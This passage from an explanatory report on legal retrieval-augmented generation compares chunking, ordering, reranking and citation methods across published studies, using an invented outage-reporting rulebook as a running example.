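The improvement also depends on the type of question. A third of the questions are factual, a third are about particular clauses, and a third involve cross-references. On civil procedure, recall rose from 0.311 to 0.575 for cross-reference questions but only from 0.102 to 0.114 for factual ones. The researchers note that the civil questions tend to quote Order and Rule numbers, which the prefix adds to each chunk. Officers who can already quote the rule number have the least need for the search. However, number matching cannot explain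 the whole effect, because recall for factual questions on the criminal code rose from 0.383 to 0.725.

The scoring also favors chunks that coincide with sections. A recursive chunk may contain the end of one section and the beginning of another, but the test checks only a section label, so it can count the chunk as a miss even though it contains the relevant text.

Singh and colleagues used AI to help write the questions for both codes and another 501 on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A single annotator checked the expected sections. A law graduate annotated 100 of the questions again, but the published agreement figure is an unfilled placeholder, "X/100". The researchers tested only retrieval, so the results do not show whether any answers improved.

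They also ran StrucChunk on 776 questions that other researchers had written about contracts. The share of the right passage's characters that appeared in the first eight chunks rose from 23.6% with the recursive baseline to 48.2% with StrucChunk. But the share of retrieved text that was relevant fell from 3.9% to 2.1%, so StrucChunk must have returned roughly four times as much text. The baseline reaches 43.6% with 32 chunks instead of eight, so most of the apparent doubling comes from retrieving more text.

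### How much the boundaries contribute

The Indian tests change all three methods at once. *NitiBench* allows a finer comparison on its Thai questions because it also tests plain sections, with no prefix or copied text. Legal experts wrote these 3,730 questions on financial law, each with one correct section. All three systems in the table use the same dense search, and the figures are again Recall@5.

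| Chunks | All questions | Section cites another | Section cites none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, up to 553 characters | 0.594 | 0.491 | 0.644 |
| One chunk per section | 0.861 | 0.813 | 0.884 |
| StrucChunk | 0.856 | 0.832 | 0.868 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that section boundaries are the dominant factor. That seems right within their method, since the prefix and the copied text together add nothing overall. But the score of 0.594 for line chunks is artificially low because *NitiBench* had discarded every line chunk that did not contain a complete section, to simplify scoring. For 1,105 questions (29.6% of the total), the right section is longer than 553 characters, so no chunk could count and the system failed automatically. On the other 2,625 questions, line chunks score 0.845.

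A working system keeps the fragments, and a fragment is often enough to locate a section, so the advantage of section boundaries is probably much smaller than 0.267. *NitiBench* also compared answers on those 2,625 questions, using GPT-4o and a retriever trained on Thai law. A grading model scored how fully the answers covered the reference answers. Line chunks scored 86.6 out of 100 and whole sections scored 86.7, so keeping sections whole made almost no difference to the answers where sections were short enough for both methods.

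A separate study, *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Singh, 2026), avoids the labelling problem. It uses 800 questions on four Indian government documents, including the civil service leave rules, and counts a question's evidence as found if any retrieved chunk contains it. With the same embedding model and plain text extraction, section-based chunks with a place prefix reached a Recall@10 of 0.949, against 0.937 for fixed cuts of 256 tokens. Recall@5 was 0.904 against 0.872. These gains are much smaller than StrucChunk's, but the questions are easier, because a language model wrote them from the source passages, as with ObliQA, and because the evidence is a short quotation that can stay whole even when a cut separates it from its condition.

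Tests on the German Civil Code give stronger support for using a document's structure. Prior and colleagues compared 21 ways of dividing and indexing its 2,455 sections on 525 questions in everyday language, such as when a tenant who has moved away can demand the return of a deposit. Searching by subsection did best, with a Recall@10 of 0.47, and searching by section reached 0.46. Searching by sentence or by smaller single statements came next, and neither differed from searching by section by a statistically significant amount. Every other method was significantly worse than searching by section, including clusters of similar provisions and summaries arranged in a tree. Fixed-size cuts and cuts chosen by a language model came last. The model-chosen cuts also took nine to twelve hours to prepare, compared with 51 seconds for sections.

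The best of these methods missed more than half of the relevant sections. As with the Korean petitions, the questions are not written in statutory language, and dividing the documents better does not change that.

The success of subsections is compatible with the advice to keep rules whole, because in this experiment they served only to locate a section, and the test then scored the whole section. A chunk containing only one subsection can omit part of a rule. For example, subsection 1 of section 122 of the code makes a person who withdraws a declaration liable for damages, and subsection 2 excludes that liability in some cases. A system can search small chunks for precise matches and still give the model the complete rule.

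The cost is length. Siddig, Tugeev and Georges (2026), in *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph*, took 12,037 German court cases, searched 58 federal codes with the facts of each case, and checked whether the results included the provisions the court had cited. Their score divides the share found among the first five results by the average chunk length in thousands of words:

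| Chunk | Score for finding the right section |
|---|---|
| Numbered item | 3.25 |
| Sentence | 3.20 |
| Subsection | 1.93 |
| Fixed 100 words | 1.10 |
| Whole section | 0.85 |

Whole sections score worse than arbitrary 100-word chunks, but this score favors retrieving less text and is a poor measure of completeness. It also obscures how low the absolute results are, since the 100-word chunks' score of 1.10 means that the first five contained only 11% of the cited sections. Adding the full section to each retrieved subsection raised the average text from 71 words to 415. That would be wasteful for most searches but seems worthwhile in compliance work, because the extra words may contain an exception to the rule.

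How much structure appears to help also depends on the method it is compared with. Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, tested 36 methods and found that groups of paragraphs worked best on legal text. Their simplest fixed-size baselines were chunks of 50 tokens or 100 characters, which are too short to hold many single rules. Beating these baselines is weak evidence of an advantage over a system that uses 800-token chunks.

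### Documents that look alike

Splitting documents at section boundaries does not stop a search from finding the right kind of clause in the wrong document. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls this document-level retrieval mismatch and measures it as the share of retrieved chunks that come from the wrong document. In a collection of 362 non-disclosure agreements, the rate was over 95%. These agreements are nearly identical except for names, dates and a few terms, and a chunk from the middle of one usually contains none of these details.

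Their remedy, summary-augmented chunking, has a language model write one summary of about 150 characters for each document and puts it in front of every chunk from that document. One question was whether Evelozcity's agreement lets the recipient independently develop similar information. Ordinary search returned the heading of another company's agreement, but with a summary that named Evelozcity, the search returned the right clause. Across four collections of contracts and privacy policies, the summaries roughly halved the mismatch rate and helped the search find more of the relevant text.

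Longer summaries and summaries from an expert-designed prompt did not help. Two legal experts wrote a prompt that asked for the features a lawyer would use to tell agreements apart, such as the parties, exclusions and duration. On the Evelozcity question, retrieval with these summaries found the right agreement but returned its opening boilerplate. Reuter and colleagues suspect that a dense summary takes up too much of an embedding that must also represent the clause. For chunks of 500 characters, doubling the summary to 300 characters reduced average recall from 41.8% to 37.8%.

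Reuter and colleagues did not test legislation or generated answers, but their findings may still apply to compliance collections, which often contain near-copies, such as the same policy for several subsidiaries or the same filing for successive years. The Ontario engineers' labels for exhibit and rate case year serve a similar purpose.

On the German Civil Code, short prefixes written by a language model for each chunk did worse than plain sections, probably because of the kind of questions asked. A prefix helps when the question names something that the chunk's own text lacks, such as a company or a section number, but a tenant asking about a deposit names neither.

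### Copying in cross-references

Some provisions make little sense without the text they cite. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) gives the example of a rule that the police shall be reimbursed "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". Paragraph 4(1) covers officers who fail to complete their training through their own fault. A question about who recovers the costs of such an officer's training is about the same subject as paragraph 4(1), but the answer is in the reimbursement rule.

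The researchers built Danish and Polish test sets from cases like this, filtering out questions that an ordinary search could answer without the context. They then had a language model read the surrounding document and write a short explanation to precede each chunk. Even so, the best Recall@10 was 55% on the Danish set and 59% on the Polish one. The cited paragraph often ranked above the provision that contained the answer.

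StrucChunk's copied summaries produce a smaller gain on the Thai questions. Where the right section cites another, Recall@5 rises from 0.813 to 0.832, a relative gain of 2.3%. Where it cites none, recall falls from 0.884 to 0.868. The system finds the right section for about 23 more questions of the first kind and about 40 fewer of the second. The prefix changes at the same time, so the 2.3% gain may not come entirely from copying. A likely drawback of copying is that a chunk with borrowed text is partly about another provision and can displace it in the ranking.

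Fetching the cited provisions after the search gives mixed results as well. In the *NitiBench* experiments, it raised the share of relevant sections retrieved from 0.499 to 0.602 on 50 real tax inquiries. But the coverage score of GPT-4o's answers fell from 50 to 45, while that of Typhoon 70B, a model adapted to Thai, rose from 42 to 54. With 50 cases, five points amount to two or three answers, so the test is too small to settle whether this step improves answers. It does show that retrieving more of the relevant law does not guarantee a better answer.

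Copying also depends on finding the citations. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) detected 84% of the cross-references in the GDPR and 87% of those in the EU's AI Act. The references it missed included a plain one to "paragraphs 1 and 2". StrucChunk looks only for citations within the same document, so it would not connect the Korean fire-safety act to its technical standard. The 200 characters it copies are enough for the invented Rule 7.2, but in many real provisions they would end before the exceptions.

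Copies also go out of date. When the deadline in Rule 7.2 changed from 24 to 72 hours, the old deadline would have remained in the chunk for Rule 7.5, whose own text had not changed. A firm that uses this method has to rebuild every chunk that cites an amended provision.

### When the software misreads the structure

All of these methods assume that the software can identify a document's structure, but in a PDF it often has to guess. El Bachyr, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* that a PDF stores characters at positions on a page, with no marks to identify headings, paragraphs or tables. The parser, the program that extracts the text, infers these from the layout.

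India's code of civil procedure shows what happens when a parser guesses a document's structure wrongly. The code has 51 Orders, each with its own numbered Rules, so "Rule 1" is ambiguous without its Order. The headings are inconsistent in the PDF, and StrucChunk's parser mistook some Orders for chapters and gave their Rules the wrong prefixes. The system still failed on 74% of the civil questions. Singh and colleagues blame the PDF, which is plausible, but they did not repeat the test with a clean text. On the criminal code, the parser missed six sections, which caused nine of the 98 failures. The published figure of 100% section coverage can therefore refer only to the sections the parser extracted.

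In Singh's study of Indian government documents, more than 98% of the evidence survived every combination of parser and chunking method. The study counted evidence as surviving if a chunk contained at least 80% of the evidence's tokens, so a passage that had lost the word "not" would usually pass.

That error would reverse Rule 7.5, which would then begin "Rule 7.2 does apply to a small firm". *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of parsers, includes among its critical errors dropped negations, changed digits, and phrases of three to eight words lost when the parser skips a line. A search would still find the damaged rule, and a citation to it would look correct. The user would discover the error only by opening the original.

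Older documents with many tables are harder still. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tested agents on documents that include United States Treasury bulletins from as early as 1950. When the agents worked from the original PDFs, it attributed a failure rate of 40% to 50% to parsing errors. A modern rulebook should cause fewer errors, but its fee schedules and threshold tables pose some of the same problems. Some issuers publish their rules in a form that removes much of the guesswork. Siddig and colleagues extracted both the text of their German codes and its hierarchy, down to individual sentences and lettered items, from the government's official website.

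## The order of passages and what the model relies on

Even when the search retrieves every relevant provision intact, the system must put the passages in some order, because a language model reads its context as a single sequence. That order may change the model's answer, even though it would not change a lawyer's. If the order varies between runs, the same question can get different answers. A fixed ordering rule can prevent this variation, but it can also steer the model toward the wrong passage every time.

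### Sorting by score, then by structure

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, describe a test harness that they built at IBM for financial tasks. One task is answering questions about the annual reports that Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The harness sorts retrieved passages by four keys:

1. similarity score, highest first
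2. section priority, a number that ranks the parts of a document, lowest first
3. snippet number, lowest first
4. chunk number, lowest first

A later sort key matters only when all the earlier keys are tied, just as a phone book uses first names only to order people who share a surname. Suppose a search over the invented rulebook returns three passages with the scores below, and the operator has given exemptions priority 1, ordinary rules priority 2 and guidance priority 3.

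| Provision | Section priority | Score | Place | Place with scores rounded to two decimals | Place with scores rounded to one decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 7.2 | 2 | 0.8412 | 1 | 1 (0.84) | 2 (0.8) |
| Guidance on Rule 7.2 | 3 | 0.8409 | 2 | 2 (0.84) | 3 (0.8) |
| Rule 7.5 | 1 | 0.7930 | 3 | 3 (0.79) | 1 (0.8) |

Rule 7.5 determines the answer for a firm with 30 staff and has the best section priority, but the IBM rule puts it last because it has the lowest score. Section priority also doesn't affect the order of Rule 7.2 and the guidance note, because their scores differ, though only by 0.0003. If a small rewording raised the guidance note's score to 0.8413, the note would come ahead of the rule it explains.

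Regulatory precedence affects Khatchadourian and Franco's ordering only when two scores are exactly equal. This contradicts their claim that the ordering ensures "regulatory precedence governs model behavior rather than similarity scoring alone". The sort does make the order repeatable if the scores are repeatable.

Rounding the scores first makes ties common, which gives structure more influence on the order. At two decimals, section priority keeps Rule 7.2 ahead of the guidance note even if their raw scores swap. At one decimal, all three provisions tie and the exemption comes first, but an exemption from an unrelated rule that scored 0.76 would also move to the top.

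Rounding also creates a new point of instability. Suppose the guidance note scores 0.8451 and Rule 7.2 scores 0.8390. These round to 0.85 and 0.84, so the note comes first. If the note's score slips to 0.8449 on the next run, both round to 0.84 and section priority puts the rule first. Without rounding, a change of 0.0002 could not reverse two passages whose scores are about 0.006 apart. Rounding more coarsely or finely moves the boundaries but does not remove them.

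Some systems produce exact ties without rounding. Identical copies of a provision from successive editions of a law have identical embeddings and so receive the same score. Reciprocal rank fusion also often produces ties because it uses only ranks. If dense search ranks Rule 7.2 first and the guidance note second, and BM25 ranks them the other way round, both receive 1/61 + 1/62. Section priority then decides their order, so the IBM rule has more effect in a system that merges results by rank than in one that sorts by embedding similarity.

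Ties also explain why the last two keys are useful. Lin and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, studied the open-source search engine Lucene. Lucene breaks ties by an internal number that each document receives when it enters the index, and when several threads build the index at once, documents enter in an unpredictable order. Lin and Yang built five indexes from each of seven collections and found that the rankings differed, though average quality usually changed only in the fourth decimal place. Breaking ties by a permanent document number removed the variation but slowed simple searches by 18% to 26% on collections of web pages and tweets. That slowdown would hardly matter for a rulebook of a few thousand chunks.

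There is little evidence on how much the IBM rule improves the consistency of answers. Khatchadourian and Franco say that temperature zero was not enough to make outputs consistent in earlier runs, and they blame changes in the order of retrieved passages and the way servers group requests. But they report in an appendix that different retrieval orders had no effect on the consistency of outputs at temperature zero. Both statements could be true if the appendix test compared only repeated runs with the same order, not runs with different orders. They do not specify in the appendix which comparison they made.

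The paper also has no test without the ordering rule. The harness introduced the rule together with fixed random seeds and output checks, so the results cannot show what the ordering contributed. With all three in place, a 120-billion-parameter model still gave identical answers in only 12.5% of runs.

### Making legal status count

Other systems use legal status directly to order passages. *Legal-R1* (2026) describes an agentic system that scores each past case by a weighted combination of its relevance and the authority of the court that decided it. In the outage example, suppose a system adds 0.9 times the similarity score to 0.1 times an authority score, which is 1 for rules and 0.5 for guidance. Rule 7.2 then gets 0.857, Rule 7.5 gets 0.814 and the guidance note gets 0.807. The exemption, Rule 7.5, ranks above the guidance note but still below Rule 7.2, because the two rules have equal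 authority. A score for formal status cannot show that an exemption prevails over a rule, because that depends on the exemption's content.

*LawCompass* (2026) describes a system that groups statutes and cases by level of authority and instructs the model to present and cite the higher levels first. This should help keep guidance from displacing a rule, but it has the same limit. *ContextLens* (2026) comes closer to how a lawyer would proceed. It sorts the parts of a regulation by function, starting with provisions on scope, followed by special conditions, specific provisions and general principles. For each part, a model first decides whether it applies to the case, and only then whether it permits or prohibits the conduct. On the outage question, such a system would consider the special condition for small firms before the general deadline. However, the method depends on someone labeling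 every part correctly and requires many more model calls.

### Reordering by a second model

A reranker can change the order much more than a tie-breaking rule can. The cross-encoders described earlier score one passage at a time, while a listwise reranker is a language model that receives the question with a numbered list of passages and writes out the numbers in order of relevance. When the list is long, it ranks the passages in overlapping windows, often 20 passages wide and moving ten at a time, so that the best passages from one window are ranked again in the next.

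Maharjan and Yadav (2026), in *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking*, tested reranking with a cross-encoder on policy documents from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They asked a seven-billion-parameter model ten questions under three conditions: with no documents, with the three chunks whose embeddings were closest to the question, and with three chunks that the cross-encoder chose from the closest ten. They scored each answer for faithfulness, meaning how well the source text supports it, and for relevance to the question. They report that reranking raised faithfulness from 0.62 to 0.80 and conclude that a second stage is essential, but the averages of their scores for the ten questions differ from the ones they report.

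| Average over ten questions | No documents | Embedding search | With reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, as published | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Faithfulness, recalculated | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Relevance, as published | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Relevance, recalculated | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The published table seems to have swapped two figures, the faithfulness of the reranked system and the relevance of the system without a reranker. In the recalculated averages, reranking left relevance unchanged and raised faithfulness by 0.08. Faithfulness improved on four questions, fell on three and stayed the same on three. The whole gain comes from one question, about laws on reporting infectious diseases. The embedding search found nothing useful for it and scored 0, while the reranked system scored 0.80. Without that question, both systems average 0.69. Compliance staff need this kind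 of improvement on questions about reporting duties, but one case does not show how often reranking provides it.

Listwise rerankers are also sensitive to order. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 20 candidate passages for each question and put the relevant one at each position in turn. Existing rerankers did worse when the relevant passage appeared later in the list. They attribute this partly to the architecture of language models, which tends to give early text more attention, and partly to training data in which the relevant passage is usually near the top. When a reranker leaves passages out of its output, a common fix is to append them in their original order, which preserves the first search's mistakes.

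Their remedy gives more weight in training to rarely seen movements, such as a passage rising from the bottom of the list to the top, and shows each passage to the model in many positions. The retrained reranker performed almost equally well at every position. When they shuffled the input on ten datasets, its average score for ranking quality fell only from 52.4 to 52.0, while a comparable reranker's score fell from 51.6 to 49.8. However, the retraining slightly worsened performance when the relevant passage was already among the first three.

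That tradeoff seems poor for most searches, since the relevant passage is usually near the top. It is more attractive in compliance work. The first search ranks a provision such as Rule 7.5 low because it is worded as an exemption. Such a provision is the most important one for a reranker to move up, but an ordinary listwise reranker is biased against doing so.

### Rerankers on legal text

*LegalBench-RAG* (2024), which used 776 questions about contracts and privacy policies, reported that a reranker from Cohere made results worse. It suggested that a general-purpose reranker was poorly suited to legal text.

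It is unclear how much the reranker harms recall. Adding it lowered recall over the first eight chunks from 34.5% to 26.3% with fixed-size chunks, and from 26.3% to 24.3% with recursive splitting. But the published results for fixed-size chunks with the reranker are nearly identical to those for recursive splitting without it, across four datasets and seven cut-offs. Two different systems are very unlikely to produce such similar results, so one table is probably a copy of the other. The larger drop may therefore be an error, and the smaller one is modest.

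Newer tests of rerankers are divided. *LRAGE* (2025), a tool for evaluating legal RAG, found that a reranker trained on general text did not improve answers to a set of legal questions. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) found that five of six ready-made rerankers were worse at picking out good search results than a rule that treated every result as good. That rule was hard to beat because about two thirds of the results were good, as its F1 score of 80.3% implies. F1 also measures how well a reranker separates good results from bad, so a reranker with a poor score might still put them in a sensible order. Further training on the defenders' own data brought a large improvement.

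*LegalPincite* (2026) had several rerankers reorder the top 50 results of a word-matching search over European Union case law. Overall, it found that word matching could outperform rerankers that had not been trained on the task. A general-purpose reranker also beat the legal ones on two of the paper's tasks, so legal training alone does not guarantee better reranking.

*Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) reports the strongest result in favor of reranking. The right provision came first for 72.3% of questions with a reranker and 44.7% without one. When the reranker was removed, the right provision lost first place on 76 questions and gained it on three. The reranker was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial language model, which compared 40 candidates in a single prompt. That may explain the difference from the disappointing tests, most of which used dedicated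 ranking models. The tests also differ in language, documents and what counts as a right answer, so the type of reranker is only the most likely of several explanations.

A language-model reranker can also follow instructions. In *Legal-R1*, the agent that requests a statute includes a short description of what it needs, such as a sentencing range or an exception clause, and the reranker orders the provisions accordingly. A compliance system could rank the outage provisions again with the instruction "find exemptions from Rule 7.2", and Rule 7.5 would then come first instead of third.

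### Lost in the middle, and since

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that language models used documents at the beginning and end of a long context better than those in the middle. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the answer was in a middle document. Some developers responded by placing the highest-ranked passages at the beginning and end of the context.

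Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment in October 2026 on newer models and in four languages. For each question, they placed the one document that contained the answer first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last among 19 others. They used 500 questions per language, so each model answered 2,500 prompts per language. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for five of the eight models.

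| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4, 1.6 trillion | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did best with the answer at the beginning or the end, but the effect is far smaller than it was for GPT-3.5. GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points in English is about ten questions out of 500. Part of that gap may be chance, because the best and worst of five results would usually differ even if position had no effect. But position still matters for a bank that runs a very small model on its own machines, and it may matter for one that works in Arabic, even with a very large model.

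Models that reason at length before they answer do better still. Li and colleagues ran two DeepSeek models with and without this step. They found that reasoning made accuracy more even across positions, and they describe such models as nearly immune to position effects. They also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. In 25, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting information in the documents, and in 18 it had missed the most relevant document. The other 22 had no clear explanation. Reasoning takes more time and money, but compliance staff can usually wait a minute for an answer.

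### Passages that resemble the right one

Li and colleagues drew the 19 other documents at random from the same dataset, so most had nothing to do with the question. A retrieval system instead selects the passages that most resemble the user's question. In the outage case, the passages around Rule 7.5 would be Rule 7.2, its superseded version and the guidance note.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost at the End*, tested how the position of the right passage affects accuracy on questions about images that needed an encyclopedia to answer. They gave each model the right passage and nine wrong ones that a strong search program had ranked highly, and moved only the right passage. One model with seven billion parameters answered 45.2% of questions correctly with the right passage first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last. Across three models of seven or eight billion parameters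 and two sets of questions, accuracy was 16 to 26 percentage points higher with the right passage first than with it last. Removing the images did not shrink the gap, which suggests that position would also matter with text alone.

A 32-billion-parameter version of one model still lost 10.5 points. As the right passage moved from first place to last, the rate at which the model took its answer from a wrong passage rose from 20.8% to 41.8%, and that passage was usually one the search had ranked first or second. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the October study had a gap of only 3.5 points in English. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the most likely reason for the contrast is that near-misses, unlike random documents, give the model a plausible wrong answer.

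Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, reach a more reassuring conclusion. They gave four models the top five passages from a real search on trivia questions and compared several orderings of them. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly under three of these orderings.

| Model | Best match first | Best match last | Random order |
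|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 |

No order was significantly better than a random one, including two that the researchers designed around each model's preferred positions. Sorting by score, as the IBM rule does, gave the lowest figure in every row, though the differences are small. Cuconasu and colleagues explain that a good search puts misleading passages near the top along with the relevant ones, so any order that favors the relevant passages also favors the misleading ones. For over 60% of questions, the top ten results of an embedding search included at least one strongly misleading passage, defined as one that does not contain the answer but would lead the model to give an answer more than 80% of the time.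 In a controlled test on the Qwen model, adding one such passage lowered accuracy by about six points, while moving the relevant passage among harmless ones changed it by less than four. On this evidence, a firm gains more by keeping superseded rules out of the context than by rearranging the passages in it.

These averages can stay level while individual answers change, because an order that corrects one answer may make another wrong. This matters to a compliance officer, who relies on individual answers. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect per question. They gave small models five documents, one of them relevant, in eight random orders and counted how many orders produced the most common answer. On a set of quiz questions, a three-billion-parameter Llama model gave its most common answer in 81% of the orders on average.

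Telling this model to ignore the order made no difference. Training it on many orders of the same examples raised its agreement across orders to 86% but lowered its accuracy from 58.7% to 56.3%, because it gave the same wrong answer more often. A method that rewarded answers that were both stable and correct raised agreement to 85% and accuracy to 62.5%. A firm that measures only whether answers stay the same after reordering could therefore choose the less accurate system.

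Always presenting the passages in the same order hides the model's sensitivity to order without removing it. The system may give the same answer every time, so nobody discovers that another reasonable order would have led to a different one.

### When both passages answer the question

The outage case is harder than any of these experiments. Rules 7.2 and 7.5 are both in force and give different deadlines for reporting an outage. Tests of position normally include one passage that answers the question and others that do not, so they leave out cases where a general rule and its exception both appear to answer it.

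The closest experiments use documents that contradict each other. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. When the question is whether vaping is harmful, for example, one page warns of lung disease and the other says vaping is safe. They tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

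| Documents given to the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Correct page, then incorrect page | 82.5% |
| Incorrect page, then correct page | 71.4% |

Swapping two pages so that the incorrect one came first lowered accuracy by 11 points on average and changed between 11% and 25% of answers, depending on the model. Phi-4 fell from 84.7% to 65.3%, while the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the newest of the six models, fell only from 83.6% to 81.5%. Even with the incorrect page second, the models did no better than with no documents.

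The models' own confidence was a weak safeguard. When only the incorrect page was present, limiting a model to the questions it was most confident about did not raise its accuracy. Han and colleagues trained a separate detector to recognize answers that were confidently wrong. With the incorrect page first, combining the detector's output with the model's confidence improved accuracy on the questions the system still answered by 4 to 14 points over confidence alone. The gains were larger when the system declined more questions. A compliance system could send the declined questions to a person, though the detector would need training on conflicts between rules.

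The best position for the governing provision depends on the model. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models contradictory claims from sources of different quality, such as Encyclopaedia Britannica and Reddit. Llama 3.3 did better with the reliable source first, GPT-4o did better with it last, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, showed no clear preference. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that the effect of order varied with the model and that reasoning models were less sensitive to it, o3-mini least of all. A firm that tunes the order for one model may need to retune it when the provider replaces that model.

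The number of passages on each side also affects the answer. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models that had read one document for a claim and one against it still shifted their answers when more documents repeated one side, though less than when they had started without conflicting evidence. Distinct documents had more influence than paraphrases. In the outage case, Rule 7.2 and its guidance note both concern the 72-hour period, and overlapping chunks may add a second copy of the rule, while Rule 7.5 appears only once. Removing duplicates before passing the context to the model is a simple precaution.

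Unlike two contradictory web pages, a rule and its exception are both correct. A model can often tell which web page is wrong from what it learned in training, but general knowledge cannot show which rule binds a firm with 30 staff. However, Rule 7.5 states that it displaces Rule 7.2, while a misleading web page includes no such guidance. A capable model that reads both rules will probably apply them correctly whichever comes first, but none of these experiments tests that.

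Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested exceptions but did not vary the order of passages. They gave models the full text of rules in the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B", so retrieval played no part. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. They reran the seven failed cases ten times each, and the model got all 70 runs wrong. Every error denied approval to an applicant who qualified. A prompt that told the model to check each exemption separately reduced these wrongful refusals from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

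A month later most of the failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company that is developing a rules engine as an alternative, so they have an interest in finding such failures. They also report the improvement, however. The failures were concentrated in rules with three levels of exception. On a simpler set of 43 cases, in which applicants could qualify by any of several routes, leading models made no mistakes. A current model that has all the text should be able to apply the outage rules correctly, since they have only one exemption and a definition.

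A firm can fill the gap in the research by running tests on its own rules. It needs questions for which an exception decides the answer, with the general rule, the exception and the relevant definitions all in the context. With four passages there are only 24 possible orders, so the firm can try them all. Ten passages have more than 3.6 million, so it would have to sample perhaps eight, always including pairs of orders that differ only in whether the rule or its exception comes first. It should also run each order several times to distinguish the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs, and check each answer against the rulebook, since a stable answer can still be wrong.

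## Citations: whether they exist, support the answer and were used

A compliance officer who doubts an answer will usually open the rule it cites. This may not settle the doubt, because citations can be wrong in several ways. For a firm with 30 staff, the right answer under the invented rulebook is "five business days (Rules 7.5 and 1.4)". Each answer in this table has one fault.

| Property | Faulty answer | Fault |
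|---|---|---|
| The source exists | "Five business days (Rule 7.9)" | The rulebook has no Rule 7.9. |
| The citation is precise | "Five business days (the rulebook)" | The officer would have to search the whole rulebook. |
| The source supports the statement | "Five business days (Rule 7.2)" | Rule 7.2 gives 72 hours. |
| The sources cover every condition | "Five business days (Rule 7.5)" | Nothing cited shows that a firm with 30 staff is small. |
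| The model used the source | "Five business days (Rules 7.5 and 1.4)" | The model knew the period from its training and attached the rules afterwards. |
| The source is in force | "24 hours (Rule 7.2)", to a firm with 200 staff | The 24-hour version has lapsed. |

Whether a citation exists is the easiest property to check, because a program can compare each citation with the passages the search returned. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this check to 185 legal questions in *GANDR*. An answer passed their strict test only if its conclusion was right, it had at least one citation, and every citation matched a retrieved passage. With a plain prompt, a 30-billion-parameter model reached the right conclusion 57.3% of the time, but only 38.4% of its answers passed. Two systems that split the work among several agents each had a pass rate of 21.6%. Some answers failed because they left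 out the citation markers. When the prompt prescribed a fixed order of conclusion, rule, explanation, application and conclusion again, 60.0% of answers were right and 59.5% passed.

A citation is precise if the reader can check it in reasonable time. Khatchadourian and Franco's test harness requires answers about bank filings to carry tags such as [citi_2024_10k], which points to Citigroup's entire annual report. Each of the three filings in the test has 1.4 to 1.7 million characters, or well over 200,000 words. A document that long probably contains something that seems to support almost any statement about the bank. The tags also weaken the harness's measure of factual drift, which compares two answers by their sets of tags and their figures. If one answer drew on the risk factors and another on the notes to the accounts of the same filing, the measure would show no difference in sources.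 The harness already logs which snippets it retrieved, so it could easily print the snippet number beside the tag.

Support, or citation correctness, means that the cited passage backs up the statement. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an error from a real court filing, which cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* with the right volume and a valid page but quoted a sentence that does not appear in the opinion. A program that checks only whether the citation exists would accept it.

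A set of citations covers an answer when every step the answer depends on has a source, including the definition that brings the firm within the rule. Some statements cannot have a source. For example, no single provision can show that no other exemption applies, because that claim is about everything the rulebook leaves out. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, a model stated that a contract does not address ownership of intellectual property and cited a clause on revenue sharing.

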